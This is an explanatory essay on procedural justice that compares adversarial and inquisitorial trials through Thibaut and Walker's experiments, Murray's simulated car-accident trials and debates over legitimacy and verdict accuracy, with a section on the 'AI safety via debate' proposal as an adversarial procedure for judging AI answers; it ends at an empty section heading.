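# Procedural justice and the legitimacy of verdicts from adversarial procedures

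## What are adversarial procedures, and what makes a verdict legitimate?

In an adversarial procedure, opposing sides gather and present the case and a neutral third party decides it. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker, or an investigator who works for the decision-maker, gathers and presents the evidence. Common-law countries such as the United States and England built their courts around the adversarial model, and most of continental Europe built its courts around the inquisitorial one. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people react to each model. Their work is part of the study of procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Philosophers ask why a verdict should bind a person who thinks it wrong. Both questions now also apply to AI, because some AI researchers propose having AI systems argue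 against each other in front of a judge.

### One accident, two trials

The difference is clearest when the same dispute goes through both procedures. In *A Comparative Law Experiment*, Murray (1998) did this with his students at Harvard Law School, using a simulation of a real case from Maine. Raymond Cluney, a college student, was riding without a seat belt in a friend's car. The car was going fifty miles an hour in a twenty-five zone when it hit another car that had come out of a side street with a stop sign. Cluney broke a vertebra and sued the other driver, Alfrieda Borak. A neighbour, Christina Godard, said she had seen a car roll past the sign without stopping.

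The lawyers ran nearly all of the American trial. Each side brought a full file of sworn statements, medical reports and exhibits. The lawyers called their witnesses, led them through their testimony and cross-examined the other side's witnesses. Cluney's doctor appeared as an expert for Cluney. Murray, as judge, kept order. The jury, which had only three students because no more were available, listened in silence and returned a verdict without giving reasons.

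The lawyers in the German trial began with much less material. They had only their own clients' accounts and public records such as the police report, since German practice generally forbids lawyers to interview witnesses beforehand. Murray, now presiding over a two-member court, read their detailed pleadings, questioned the parties in person and narrowed the dispute to three issues: Borak's negligence, Cluney's share of the blame, and how badly he was still hurt. The court chose which of the parties' proposed witnesses to hear, appointed the doctor as its own expert and wrote four questions for her. At the final hearing the judges questioned each witness first, beginning with an open question about what the witness remembered, and the lawyers added a few mild questions. The judges then had to find reasons for their decision that would hold up when published.

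Both courts put twenty percent of the blame on Cluney and awarded him $10,000. The match proves little, because the jury's foreman also sat as assistant judge in the German trial and so knew the first verdict when he helped to reach the second. In the American version, an investigator had found out that Godard bore Borak a grudge over some ruined shrubs, and a lawyer cross-examined her about it, while in the German version nobody knew to ask. But each American lawyer spent about 32 hours on the case, by Murray's partly estimated count, and the two German-style lawyers spent roughly nine and ten and a half.

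Murray's German court let the parties propose the witnesses, as real courts on the Continent commonly do. Diamond and Zeisel, who in 1977 reviewed the book that founded the psychological research, called the European system basically adversary. Lawyers there contest the case for opposing clients and suggest most of the evidence; the larger difference is in who questions the witnesses. Some American judges also intervene a good deal. Diamond and Zeisel complained that the inquisitorial hearing in the laboratory, where a judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties and stopped when satisfied, was at times a parody of the real thing. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) also limit the real differences to a few areas, including what the parties do before trial and how far the judge gets involved. With a recent Italian reform in view, they ask whether a non-adversarial system could adopt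 an adversarial preliminary phase. "Adversarial" and "inquisitorial" are best read as the two ends of a scale, so an experiment that contrasts the ends is not direct evidence of how people would choose between two actual courts.

### Control, voice and outcome

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, whose experiments started the field, classified procedures by who controls the process and who controls the decision. Process control is the parties' control over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, and decision control is control over the outcome. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes how common procedures allocate the two. Parties who bargain with each other keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but can still refuse any settlement. In an adversarial trial they keep process control but someone else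 decides the outcome. In a purely inquisitorial procedure they have neither.

Experimenters can vary process control and decision control separately. *Decision Control and Process Control Effect Procedural Fairness* reports a study in which 119 undergraduates went through a conflict with either much or little process control and a decision that was either binding or not. They judged the hearings with more process control fairer whether or not the decision was binding.

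Voice is the chance to state one's views to whoever decides, before or after the decision. It gives a party less than process control does. At the German hearing, the student who played Cluney had voice without much control. He wrote that his side got its say, but that he could not arrange the testimony, reinforce it or contradict it to make a point.

Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome, meaning whether people get what they deserve. Outcome favorability is how closely the outcome matches what a person wanted. A guilty defendant who goes free gets a favorable but unjust outcome. One meta-analysis in MacCoun's review found a correlation of 0.64 between ratings of procedural and distributive justice, although each also has effects of its own. This correlation complicates tests of the fair-process effect, the finding that people react better to an outcome when they think the procedure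 was fair. To test it, researchers have to hold the outcome constant or at least account for it.

Murray's trials give a hint that a party can feel more fairly treated under the procedure that leaves him with less money. On Murray's assumptions about fees, Cluney would have kept $6,517 of the American award after paying his lawyer's one-third share and an expert's bill. Under the German rule that the loser pays the costs, he would have kept the whole $10,000. Yet the student who played Cluney felt more vindicated by the jury, and he trusted the German judges less because he read their questions as possible skepticism. His reaction comes from a single memo, and no student commented on the money. All the students had also just finished a course in trial advocacy, and Murray wonders whether a real Cluney would have cared so much about shaping the trial.

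### Believed legitimate, or legitimate

The word "legitimacy" has a descriptive and a normative sense, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the descriptive sense owes most to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate when the people under it held certain beliefs about its authority. Perceived legitimacy, which surveys can measure, is people's belief that a decision or institution has a claim to their acceptance or obedience. Normative legitimacy is the moral right of a procedure or institution to settle a matter, whatever people believe. *Critical Responsiveness* opens with two questions that reflect the same distinction: why do people put up with others' power over them, and should they?

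Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. A court that hides its bribes well may be trusted without deserving it, and a scrupulous court may lose the trust of a faction that keeps losing its cases. MacCoun is troubled by the first possibility and warns that people's sensitivity to voice and respectful treatment also leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation. An authority could learn to treat people courteously without treating them fairly.

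Some philosophers think a sharp separation goes too far. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than their believing it is legitimate. *Critical Responsiveness* starts from the fit between a power structure and the values of those under it. Researchers can measure this fit, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to support the rulers. The paper therefore proposes first filtering people's preferences through a critique of how they came to believe in their rulers' legitimacy. Even on these middle positions, an approval rating is at most a starting point for a moral conclusion.

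Legitimacy in the normative sense is also distinct from correctness. John Rawls held that political institutions can be legitimate but unjust, and it seems that verdicts can likewise be legitimate but wrong. If a jury misjudges the speed of a car, the losing driver may still owe damages. If mistaken verdicts were never binding, there would be no need to ask whether a verdict was legitimate, only whether it was accurate.

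### What the studies measure

Most of the evidence about procedures concerns what people think and do, which researchers measure in several ways. Fairness ratings measure how fair a person found the hearing. Satisfaction is contentment with the experience or with the result. Acceptance is willingness to let the decision stand. Compliance is whether the person then obeys the decision, for example by paying or staying away. Trust in the institution is a more lasting attitude toward the court, police force or legislature behind the decision. MacCoun complains that a few studies use the word "compliance" for what is really an attitude.

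These measures can diverge even within one person. The student who played Borak was more comfortable with the American trial, partly because she did not know how the jury had reasoned and could attribute her loss to chance rather than real liability. She was content with the procedure but not persuaded that she had been at fault.

Larger samples show a similar split. MacCoun describes a survey in which Tom Tyler, a psychologist who has led much of the later research, and Huo asked Californians about their encounters with legal authorities. The results are standardized path coefficients, which estimate how many standard deviations one measure changes when another changes by one standard deviation and the rest stay constant.

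| Judgment of the encounter | Link with accepting the outcome | Link with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The authority was trustworthy | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| The treatment was fair | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| The outcome was fair | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Perceived trustworthiness and fair treatment were far more strongly correlated with acceptance than a fair outcome was, but all three were only weakly correlated with compliance. Tyler and Huo's explanation is that fear of force or punishment can produce compliance but cannot produce acceptance in the same way. A driver may think an officer was rude and unfair and still pay the fine. We can therefore infer rather little about behavior from a finding about acceptance. The survey is also correlational, so it cannot prove causation.

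Researchers disagree about whether fair procedures create legitimacy or legitimacy makes procedures seem fair. In 1989 Gibson analyzed an American national survey and found a correlation of 0.42 between procedural fairness and legitimacy, one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and no significant link (0.05) between fairness and acceptance. He concluded that people who already regard an institution as legitimate see its procedures as fair, and not the other way round. Tyler and a colleague replied that if fairness affects acceptance through legitimacy, the expected link is 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06, which is very close to Gibson's 0.05. This reply does not settle the matter, because the multiplication would give the same number if legitimacy came first and produced both of the others. MacCoun mostly sides with Tyler because of later evidence, and thinks the influence almost surely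 runs in both directions.

### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed an adversarial procedure for training AI systems. Developers often train these systems by having people judge their answers, which fails when an answer is too complicated for a person to judge. In the proposed protocol, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to favor whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Each system aims only to win. If one recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can answer that an expedited service takes two weeks. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty becomes the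 winning strategy, but they treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others.

The verdict serves mainly as a training signal. Over many debates the systems learn to give answers that would hold up against an opponent, and once trained they can answer without debating. A second model that predicts the human's verdicts can do most of the judging. An operator could also run a debate on a live question and act on the result. This use most resembles a trial, but nobody assigns the debaters a side, and both may argue for the same answer. More important for fairness, the two AI systems have process control, while the people affected by the decision may have none.

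Researchers can test such a protocol when someone knows the correct answers. Irving and colleagues tried it on images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as judge. When the judge saw six pixels of each image, the protocol raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The researchers could measure accuracy because every image came with its correct label.

A contested value question is one on which informed people disagree because of their values, and for which there is no agreed set of correct answers. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients, and must choose between the younger one and the one who arrived first. Doctors can check a forecast of who will survive, but not how much youth should count relative to arriving first. A researcher could score the judge against majority opinion or a panel of ethicists, but either choice already decides whose values matter,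 which is part of the dispute. There may still be a right answer, even without a standard both sides accept.

Ordinary courts face this difficulty on a smaller scale. When Murray's German-style judges had to set damages for Cluney's pain, they had no standard for telling whether a figure was right or wrong, so they multiplied his $2,500 in bills and lost wages by five and took off a fifth for the seat belt.

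Irving and colleagues concede that one can believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggest picking a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and seeing whether longer debates change the amount of bias. That could work where everyone agrees on what the bias is, but in the hospital the two sides disagree about whether a preference for the young is a bias or a principle.

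On questions about contested values, nobody can show that debate between AI systems makes a judge right more often, which is the main advantage its inventors hoped for. Trials have long drawn another kind of support, from litigants who felt they had a fair hearing and from philosophers who think a fair hearing can create a duty to accept the result. Could a debate make such a decision legitimate in either sense, even if no one ever shows that it makes the decision more accurate?

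## Why did people in Thibaut and Walker's experiments prefer adversarial hearings?

Thibaut and Walker worked at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where a National Science Foundation grant paid for a long series of experiments on trial procedure. The earliest tested how well different procedures bring out evidence and keep a judge's bias in check. The group then studied which procedures people like and think fair. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) gave a practical reason for this work in *Procedure*, arguing that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how the participants see them. Thibaut and Walker gathered the early results in a book, *Procedural Justice* (1975). Lind and Tyler dedicated their 1988 book on the subject to Thibaut and credited him with creating the field.

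In one experiment after another, American students rated the adversarial hearing fairer or chose it over the alternatives. Thibaut and Walker's group proposed that people in a serious conflict want a neutral third party to decide it, but want to control the evidence and arguments themselves. The experiments support the claim about evidence much better than the claim about who should decide.

### Ratings after a verdict

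The experiment that opened this line of work was a trial for business espionage, which Walker, LaTour, Lind and Thibaut published in 1974. As Diamond and Zeisel describe it, the experimenters led some of the accused to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each of the accused then had an adversary or an inquisitorial trial that ended in a verdict of guilty or not guilty. The two kinds of trial differed in several ways at once. In the inquisitorial trial, a single attorney, whom the judge chose and who answered to the judge, handled the case. The adversary trial had two attorneys, one of whom the accused chose and who worked for them. Afterwards, the accused and a set of observers answered questions about their satisfaction with the proceedings and the fairness of the procedure, and both groups favored the adversary trial.

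A guilty person, or anyone who fears conviction, has an obvious use for a lawyer who will put the best face on bad evidence. If that were the adversary trial's whole appeal, the observers, who had nothing at stake, would have had little reason to share the preference for it. Since either kind of trial could end in either verdict, the researchers could also compare people who lost under one procedure with people who lost under the other. Looking back on this work, Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) reported that people see a procedure that lets them argue their case as fairer even when it leaves them with a poor outcome. The espionage trial could not show which feature of the adversary procedure people liked, but LaTour separated the features in a later experiment.

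Lind and other colleagues examined the effect of the verdict more closely in *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980). They led 111 male undergraduates, who knew they were innocent, to believe they were charged with wrongdoing. After an adversary or a nonadversary trial, the experimenters told each man that he had been found innocent or guilty. Some men rated the trial before hearing the verdict and others afterwards, which helps to separate reactions to the hearing from reactions to the result. The men thought the adversary procedure was fairer. They also thought the verdict was fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased when it followed an adversary trial.

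The form of the hearing affected how accurate the men thought the verdict was, which is odd because each of them already knew the truth about his own case and could tell whether the verdict was right. This is good evidence that an adversary hearing raises the perceived legitimacy of a result, but a procedure that makes verdicts look more accurate need not make them so. The sample also limits the finding. All the participants were men who believed they were innocent, so every man who lost had lost a case he deserved to win. The experiment therefore does not show how people react when they lose and know that they should have, although the espionage trial did include some who thought they were guilty.

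### Choosing before the hearing

Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) distinguish the choices people make before a hearing from their evaluations after it. This distinction helps sort the North Carolina experiments, because people choosing a procedure in advance may be thinking about how to win, while people rating one afterwards already know the result.

In 1974, Thibaut, Walker, LaTour and Houlden used an idea from John Rawls to study which procedures people choose in advance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or place in society. Nobody could then tailor the rules to their own advantage. The experimenters varied how much evidence each side had, telling some participants that the evidence favored them and others that it was against them. A third group chose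 without knowing which side they would later be on. All of them considered five procedures: adversary, inquisitorial, bargaining without a third party, and two kinds of hearing in which either one or two investigators collected the evidence for the judge.

LaTour and colleagues report that people in every role preferred the adversary procedure. The hearing with two investigators came second, followed by the inquisitorial hearing, the single-investigator hearing and, last, bargaining. But people with the better evidence liked the inquisitorial and single-investigator hearings more than their opponents did, and people with the worse evidence liked the adversary hearing and bargaining more. People behind the veil chose procedures that they thought helped the weaker side but gave both sides a channel to the judge and some control, and they judged these procedures fair.

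A 1990 review essay, *The Origins and Consequences of Procedural Fairness*, attributes the same results to self-interest, since each side leaned toward whatever would help it. Self-interest explains the differences between the roles fairly well, but it explains the ranking less well, because people with most of the evidence on their side still put the adversary hearing first while believing that it was more favorable to their opponents. Self-interest and fairness are hard to distinguish among the people behind the veil, who did not know which side they would be on, because anyone who might have the weaker case would choose protection for the weaker side out of prudence. Rawls's device works by making prudence and impartiality coincide, so this result does not count against the researchers. But a student waiting to learn which side of a single case would be his knows far more about his prospects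 than the people in Rawls's thought experiment, so his choice is weaker evidence about what is fair.

### Giving up the decision and keeping the evidence

The experiments that open Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book examined why people want a judge at all. The researchers varied whether people were short of time, whether they had an agreed standard for settling the matter, and whether they were competing or depended on each other. *Some Determinants of Preference for Modes of Conflict Resolution* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) describes a design of this kind with five procedures to choose from. People wanted a more powerful third party when time was short, when a standard existed and when they were competing. In another of the book's experiments, on a hypothetical contract dispute, mediators produced fewer settlements when the two sides' interests were clearly opposed. Thibaut and Walker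 concluded that people in such a conflict will hand the decision to an outsider because they cannot reach one themselves.

Once a party has given up the decision, it can influence the outcome mainly through the evidence. LaTour and colleagues apply this reasoning to a dispute in which one side has a very weak defense. The side with the stronger evidence will impress the judge however the hearing runs. The weaker side needs to arrange the facts in the most persuasive order and add whatever arguments it can devise, so it has the most to fear from a judge who controls the presentation and may be arbitrary. On this theory, process control is valuable as a means to a better outcome, which is why later writers call the theory instrumental. In an adversary hearing, a third party decides but the disputants control the presentation, which would explain its popularity.

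In a 1978 paper, Houlden, LaTour, Walker and Thibaut separately tested control over the presentation of evidence and control over the final decision, and found that the two had independent effects on which procedures people preferred. People in the third party's position cared more than litigants did about controlling the decision and less about controlling the evidence. Tyler and colleagues count this study among those that clearly link liking for a procedure with instrumental considerations, such as how favorable people expect the outcome to be and how much control over it they think they have. It is the cleanest support for the theory, though it concerns preferences rather than reactions to an actual hearing.

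LaTour and colleagues' *Procedure* reports a larger experiment that tested whether people would divide up procedures in this way without prompting. Earlier questionnaires had supplied the features for people to judge by. This time the researchers gave neutral descriptions of twelve procedures, labeled with letters instead of names, to 96 undergraduates and 32 law students at Chapel Hill and to equal numbers in Hamburg. In the assault case they used, Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The file held ten statements that favored Zemp and four that favored Adams, and the winner was to get five dollars. The undergraduates played the disputants, some without yet knowing which man they would be, and the law students played the third party.

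Half of the participants then scored how similar each pair of procedures was. A computer program turned the scores into a map on which procedures that people found similar lie close together. Three dimensions were enough to account for the differences. The other half rated each procedure on fifteen attributes, and the researchers labeled the dimensions by checking which attributes rose or fell along them. The most prominent dimension was the third party's control over the decision. Another, which hardly affected preferences, was whether the procedure involved representatives or investigators. The last was how much chance the side with the stronger evidence had to present it. The table gives the positions, averaged over both cities, of the six procedures in which a third party decides.

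| Procedure | Who puts the evidence to the third party | Third party's control of the decision | Stronger side's chance to present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A representative chosen by each disputant | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Arbitration | The disputants themselves | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Two investigators | Investigators who work for the third party, one per disputant | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Autocratic | The disputants, when the third party asks | 0.96 | −0.69 |
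| One investigator, passive judge | The investigator, who presents both cases | 1.21 | −0.74 |
| One investigator, active judge | The investigator, when the judge asks | 1.26 | −1.24 |

The adversary hearing scored highest on the chance to present evidence, and the Chapel Hill students liked it best of the twelve procedures. They liked bargaining least. These results fit the theory well, but the fit is worse when we separate the roles. The next table shows how closely the students' preferences followed each dimension. A figure near zero means that the dimension had little to do with what they wanted.

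| Role at Chapel Hill | Third party's control of the decision | Stronger side's chance to present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disputant with weaker evidence | −0.08 | 0.53 |
| Disputant with stronger evidence | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Disputant who did not yet know | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Third party | 0.85 | 0.43 |

Everyone wanted a good opportunity to present evidence. But the preference for an outsider to decide was statistically reliable only among the third parties, who would make the decision, and among disputants who did not yet know their side. Uncertainty may have made these disputants more objective, as LaTour and colleagues suggest, but real litigants usually have some idea of how strong their evidence is, and the students in that position showed no reliable preference about who should decide. In Hamburg, students in every role disliked letting a third party decide.

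The fairness ratings are even harder to reconcile with the idea that people gladly hand the decision over. On the shared map, procedures seemed less fair the more the third party controlled the decision, and fairer the more evidence the stronger side could present. The Chapel Hill students tended to prefer having an outsider decide, even though this seemed less fair. They may have thought an unfair decision better than none, since certainty that somebody would decide was almost perfectly correlated with third-party control. People can prefer a procedure without judging it fair, and researchers in this field have sometimes inferred one from the other too quickly.

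Process control also failed to appear on the map as the separate dimension the researchers had predicted. The students' ratings of who controlled the presentation of evidence mostly went together with their ratings of who controlled the decision. LaTour and colleagues attribute this to the wording, since "control over the process of evidence presentation" may have sounded like control over formalities, such as who speaks when. Ratings on the neighboring item, about the opportunity to present evidence, came out as they had expected. Their explanation is plausible, particularly given Houlden's result, but they offered it after seeing the data. It also leaves open what the students valued, because an opportunity to present evidence is closer to voice than to control. A person can have a full chance to speak in a hearing that someone else runs.

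In one experiment in their 1975 book, Thibaut and Walker had the judge in an adversary trial play either a very active or a very passive part. They expected people who faced the active judge to feel less in control. According to Diamond and Zeisel, the judge's behavior made no difference to perceptions of justice. Perhaps the active judge did not reduce the parties' control, in which case the experiment did not test the theory. Or perhaps people do not mind a judge who intervenes as long as their own lawyer still presents their case. Either way, the result fits poorly with LaTour and colleagues' 1976 warning that an "interested or activist decisionmaker" was likely to reduce satisfaction with a hearing.

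### The missing Continental court

The critics' best-known complaint was that no European court resembles the inquisitorial hearing in the laboratory. Damaška, a scholar of comparative law, raised questions of this kind in 1975, as did Hayden and Anderson in 1979. The procedure texts in the appendix to LaTour and colleagues' article show how large the gap was. In the autocratic hearing, nobody represents either side. In the single-investigator hearings, the disputants also have no lawyers, and an investigator appointed by the third party collects the facts from both of them. The researchers describe German civil procedure at some length in a footnote, but none of their twelve procedures combined an active judge with lawyers who worked for the parties.

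In the experiment on active and passive judges, which comes nearest to that combination, the active judge did not make the hearing seem less fair. If a Continental hearing is roughly an adversary hearing in which the judge does more of the work, then the program's evidence gives little reason to expect litigants to think it less fair. This is an inference from a null result, and a judge who is active in an American-style trial still does less than a German judge. But it supports Diamond and Zeisel's conclusion that the adversary mode's success in the laboratory can hardly show which real system is better. They suspected that the best arrangement might lie between the extremes.

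Their objection about compromise is just as serious. Most real lawsuits with opposed interests end in a settlement before trial, often without even informal help from a judge, but the experiments meant to show why people want a third party to decide did not let the parties compromise. The ban remained in the 1976 study, where participants were reminded that they could not divide the five dollars under any of the twelve procedures. Bargaining under such a rule means persuading the other person to give up the whole prize, so it is unsurprising that the Chapel Hill students liked it least. LaTour and colleagues defend the setup by saying that most disputes that need official intervention are conflicts of interest, in which one side can win only if the other loses. But money and blame can both be divided, and in Murray's simulated car accident both courts put part of the fault on the injured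 passenger. The ban on compromise therefore builds in the condition under which people are supposed to want a judge, which is another reason to doubt the half of the theory about giving up the decision.

The participants were also nearly all students, and Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) add that the American ones were mostly of European descent. Diamond and Zeisel wondered whether college-educated people might be less willing than others to give an outsider the power to decide. LaTour and colleagues had already defended their student sample in 1976. They wrote that they were testing how one variable depends on another, which doesn't rely on a random sample the way a survey does. This would be a good defense if students and other people differed only in how strongly they hold the same preferences, but the group's later work casts some doubt on that. Houlden studied plea bargaining, in which a defendant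 agrees to plead guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence, with undergraduates and with inmates of a Florida county detention center. Anderson and Hayden (1981) report in *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice* that the two groups' answers differed in a number of ways. They praised Houlden for including the inmates, who probably knew more about how plea bargaining works.

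### Theory or policy

In *Theory testing, theory development, and laboratory research on legal issues* (1979), Lind and Walker defended the use of laboratory experiments to study legal issues. In their account, a researcher derives a prediction from a theory, tests it in a controlled setting and revises the theory if the prediction fails. The experiment has to include the variables in the theory, but it does not have to resemble a courtroom. They criticized what they called "raw empiricist" research, which collects findings about legal institutions without a theory to organize them, but they thought field studies were essential for judging particular reforms.

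Anderson and Hayden accepted that simulations are useful for testing theories, but objected to how the group used the results. Thibaut and Walker had recommended adversarial proceedings in disputes over federal disability benefits, teacher dismissals and student suspensions. LaTour and colleagues had criticized two recent Supreme Court decisions, one of which allowed the government to stop a man's disability payments without first holding an evidentiary hearing. Anderson and Hayden argued that researchers who tell courts what to do are assuming that the laboratory resembles the courts, so they cannot dismiss a complaint that it does not.

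They also doubted that testing a theory would by itself expose its limits. Suppose people prefer adversary hearings for accidents but not for broken contracts. If every experiment concerns an accident, a theory that people prefer adversary hearings will pass every test, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that it holds for all disputes. Their remedy was to report the theory as confirmed only for the kind of dispute tested.

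Anderson and Hayden used plea bargaining as an example of what can go wrong. Houlden had recommended letting defendants attend the bargaining session and speak whenever they thought it would help. Anderson and Hayden pointed out that some lower courts hold no such session, because the lawyers match the charge and the defendant's record to a going rate. In a Florida field study of conferences that defendants could attend, only 19 percent of the defendants who came made more than five comments, compared with 25 percent of the victims and 88 percent of the police. The defendants were also the least satisfied of the three groups. Anderson and Hayden concede that the presence of a judge may have intimidated them, and the comparison is only a correlation. Still, the study points to a problem that laboratory experiments can easily miss, which is that people may not use the control they are given.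 An experimenter can be fairly sure that a student will use control over the evidence, because the file is short and the instructions are clear, but a defendant with the same formal right may not know which facts matter or may not dare to contradict his own lawyer.

Houlden replied in *A Philosophy of Science Perspective on the Validity of Research Conclusions* (1981) that her critics had misunderstood when research needs to replicate reality, misconceived the nature of theory, drawn needless distinctions between kinds of realism and misrepresented her article. Both sides had a case on the main point. Lind and Walker's defense is enough to protect the claim that people think a hearing is fairer when the parties, rather than the judge, present the evidence, because that claim concerns two variables that the experiments varied. But the defense does not support a claim that people see American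 trials as fairer than German ones, or that a welfare office should hold adversary hearings. Those claims depend on what the real institutions are like, and on whether claimants have lawyers or could make use of a hearing without one. LaTour and colleagues were more careful here than their critics allowed, since they acknowledged that satisfaction is only one criterion and that procedures which give control to the parties may cost more.

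Evidence from actual litigants gives less support to the idea that disputants want to hand over the decision. The Resolution Systems Institute summarizes research in which parties to civil cases rated mediation well above arbitration. Parties can refuse a result in mediation, so this preference could mean that they want to keep control of the decision. But they also gave low ratings to nonbinding arbitration, where they could refuse the result too, so decision control cannot be the whole reason.

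The finding about process control has held up better, but its explanation is in more doubt. If people want to control the evidence only to influence a judge's decision, process control should matter much less when the decision does not bind them. Yet in the experiment by Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983) described earlier, process control affected how fair people thought the procedure was even when the decision was not binding.

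## Do adversarial hearings produce more accurate verdicts, and does the public care?

The wrongly accused men in Lind's 1980 experiment thought a verdict was more accurate when it followed an adversary trial. Defenders of the American trial have long claimed that its verdicts really are more accurate. They argue that two partisan lawyers will find more of the relevant facts than an impartial inquiry would, and that a judge who hears both sides will be slower to jump to a conclusion. Thibaut and Walker's group tested both claims in the early 1970s. The results support a narrower version of each claim, but neither experiment measured whether a verdict was correct.

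### Buying facts

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in the tavern case of Adams and Zemp, where the issue was self-defense. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and had five chances to use points to buy facts from the experimenter. Each new fact cost more points than the last, to imitate the growing effort of a real investigation, and the students believed that leftover points would add to their pay.

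Half of the students were "client-centered", meaning they worked for one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The others were "court-centered". The experimenters told them to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the result. Each student also knew which role the opposing attorney had. Two client-centered attorneys made an adversary system, and two court-centered attorneys made an inquisitorial system. Pairing one of each made a mixed system, which Lind and colleagues compared to a German criminal court. The experimenters also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student bought favored his side.

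The client-centered students searched harder than the court-centered students only when the evidence was unfavorable to their client. When 25 percent of the facts were favorable, the client-centered students bought 26 facts on average, and the court-centered students bought about 20. When the evidence was balanced or favorable, the two groups did not differ reliably.

The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Court-centered students passed on almost exactly the mix they had found, while client-centered students held back nearly everything that hurt their client. When the evidence was evenly balanced, both the adversary pairs and the inquisitorial pairs presented a balanced set. When only 25 percent of the evidence favored one side, the inquisitorial pairs kept that share at 25 percent, but the adversary pairs raised it to 36 percent. The mixed pairs always helped the partisan's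 side, raising its share from 25 to 33 percent when it was the weaker side and from 75 to 88 percent when it was the stronger.

All the systems put roughly the same number of different facts before the judge, between 18 and 20. The adversary system did not bring out more facts overall, as its defenders had expected it to, but instead shifted the evidence toward the side that was losing. Lind and colleagues saw a benefit in this, because an investigation can by chance turn up an unrepresentative set of facts, which a pair of neutral attorneys will pass on to the judge. They acknowledged in a footnote that if the facts do represent the whole case, the shift will make the judge see the stronger side's claim as weaker than it is. The experiment could not show whether lopsided evidence arises more often by chance or because one side is in the wrong, and it ended before anyone judged the case.

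Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that real lawyers would search as hard for a losing client as these students did. Each student had only one case, while a public defender with too many may spend his time on those he can win and seek plea bargains in the rest.

### Judges who expect guilt

The evidence on hasty judges comes from an experiment that Thibaut, Walker and Lind published in 1972. College students judged a similar tavern fight after hearing fifty short factual statements, half suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and half that he had not. The experimenters first read some students a series of other cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful, so that they would expect this defendant to be guilty too. In the adversary version, a prosecutor presented the damaging statements and a defense counsel the favorable ones. In the other version, one person presented all fifty,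 still sorted into the two groups.

The form of the presentation made no reliable difference to the verdicts of students who had not heard the other cases. Among students who had heard them, more found the defendant guilty when one person presented everything. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect partisans to slant the facts and discount what they hear, but are less critical when the speaker seems balanced.

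Damaška, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, accepted the result but denied that it had anything to do with accuracy. Nobody had established whether the defendant's response was lawful, so the students who followed their prejudice may have been right. A procedure that makes prejudiced judges convict less often should reduce wrongful convictions, but it may add wrongful acquittals. Researchers can count the total errors only if they know the correct verdicts.

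Damaška also thought the experiment compared the wrong things. The students took the fifty statements as true and never had to decide whether to believe a witness, so the exercise was more like hearing closing arguments, which Continental courts also hold as a contest between two sides. In the supposedly nonadversary version the judges only listened, although Damaška considered questioning by the judge the essence of Continental procedure. The evidence was also perfectly balanced, so a slight influence could decide the verdict. He suspected that the difference might disappear if the students had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

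He proposed a better test, in which researchers would film a staged crime, show the film to witnesses, hold both kinds of trial, and check each judge's findings against the film. This could measure accuracy about what he called external facts, such as the speed of a car, but he deliberately left out whether the driver had been careless. That question requires measuring conduct against a legal standard, and he thought that calling such a judgment "true" could mean only that it fits the law. On this view, even an ideal accuracy experiment would not cover disputes about values.

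Damaška expected each procedure to produce its own kinds of error. A Continental judge reads the file before the hearing, forms a theory and becomes more receptive to evidence that fits it. In a common-law trial, witnesses may unconsciously fill gaps in their memories with what the lawyer who prepares them seems to want, and cross-examination can make a reliable witness look doubtful. Both lawyers can also miss something important. In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier (2014) retells the case of Sally Clark, an English lawyer whom a jury convicted of murdering her two infant sons. A pediatrician put the odds of two natural cot deaths in one family at 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied the odds of a single death, 1 in 8,543, by themselves, as though a second death were unrelated to the first. The lawyers, the judge and several appeal judges all missed the error at first, and Clark spent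 more than three years in prison. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that opposing lawyers can fail to rebut a mistaken claim.

### Advocates who come to believe their side

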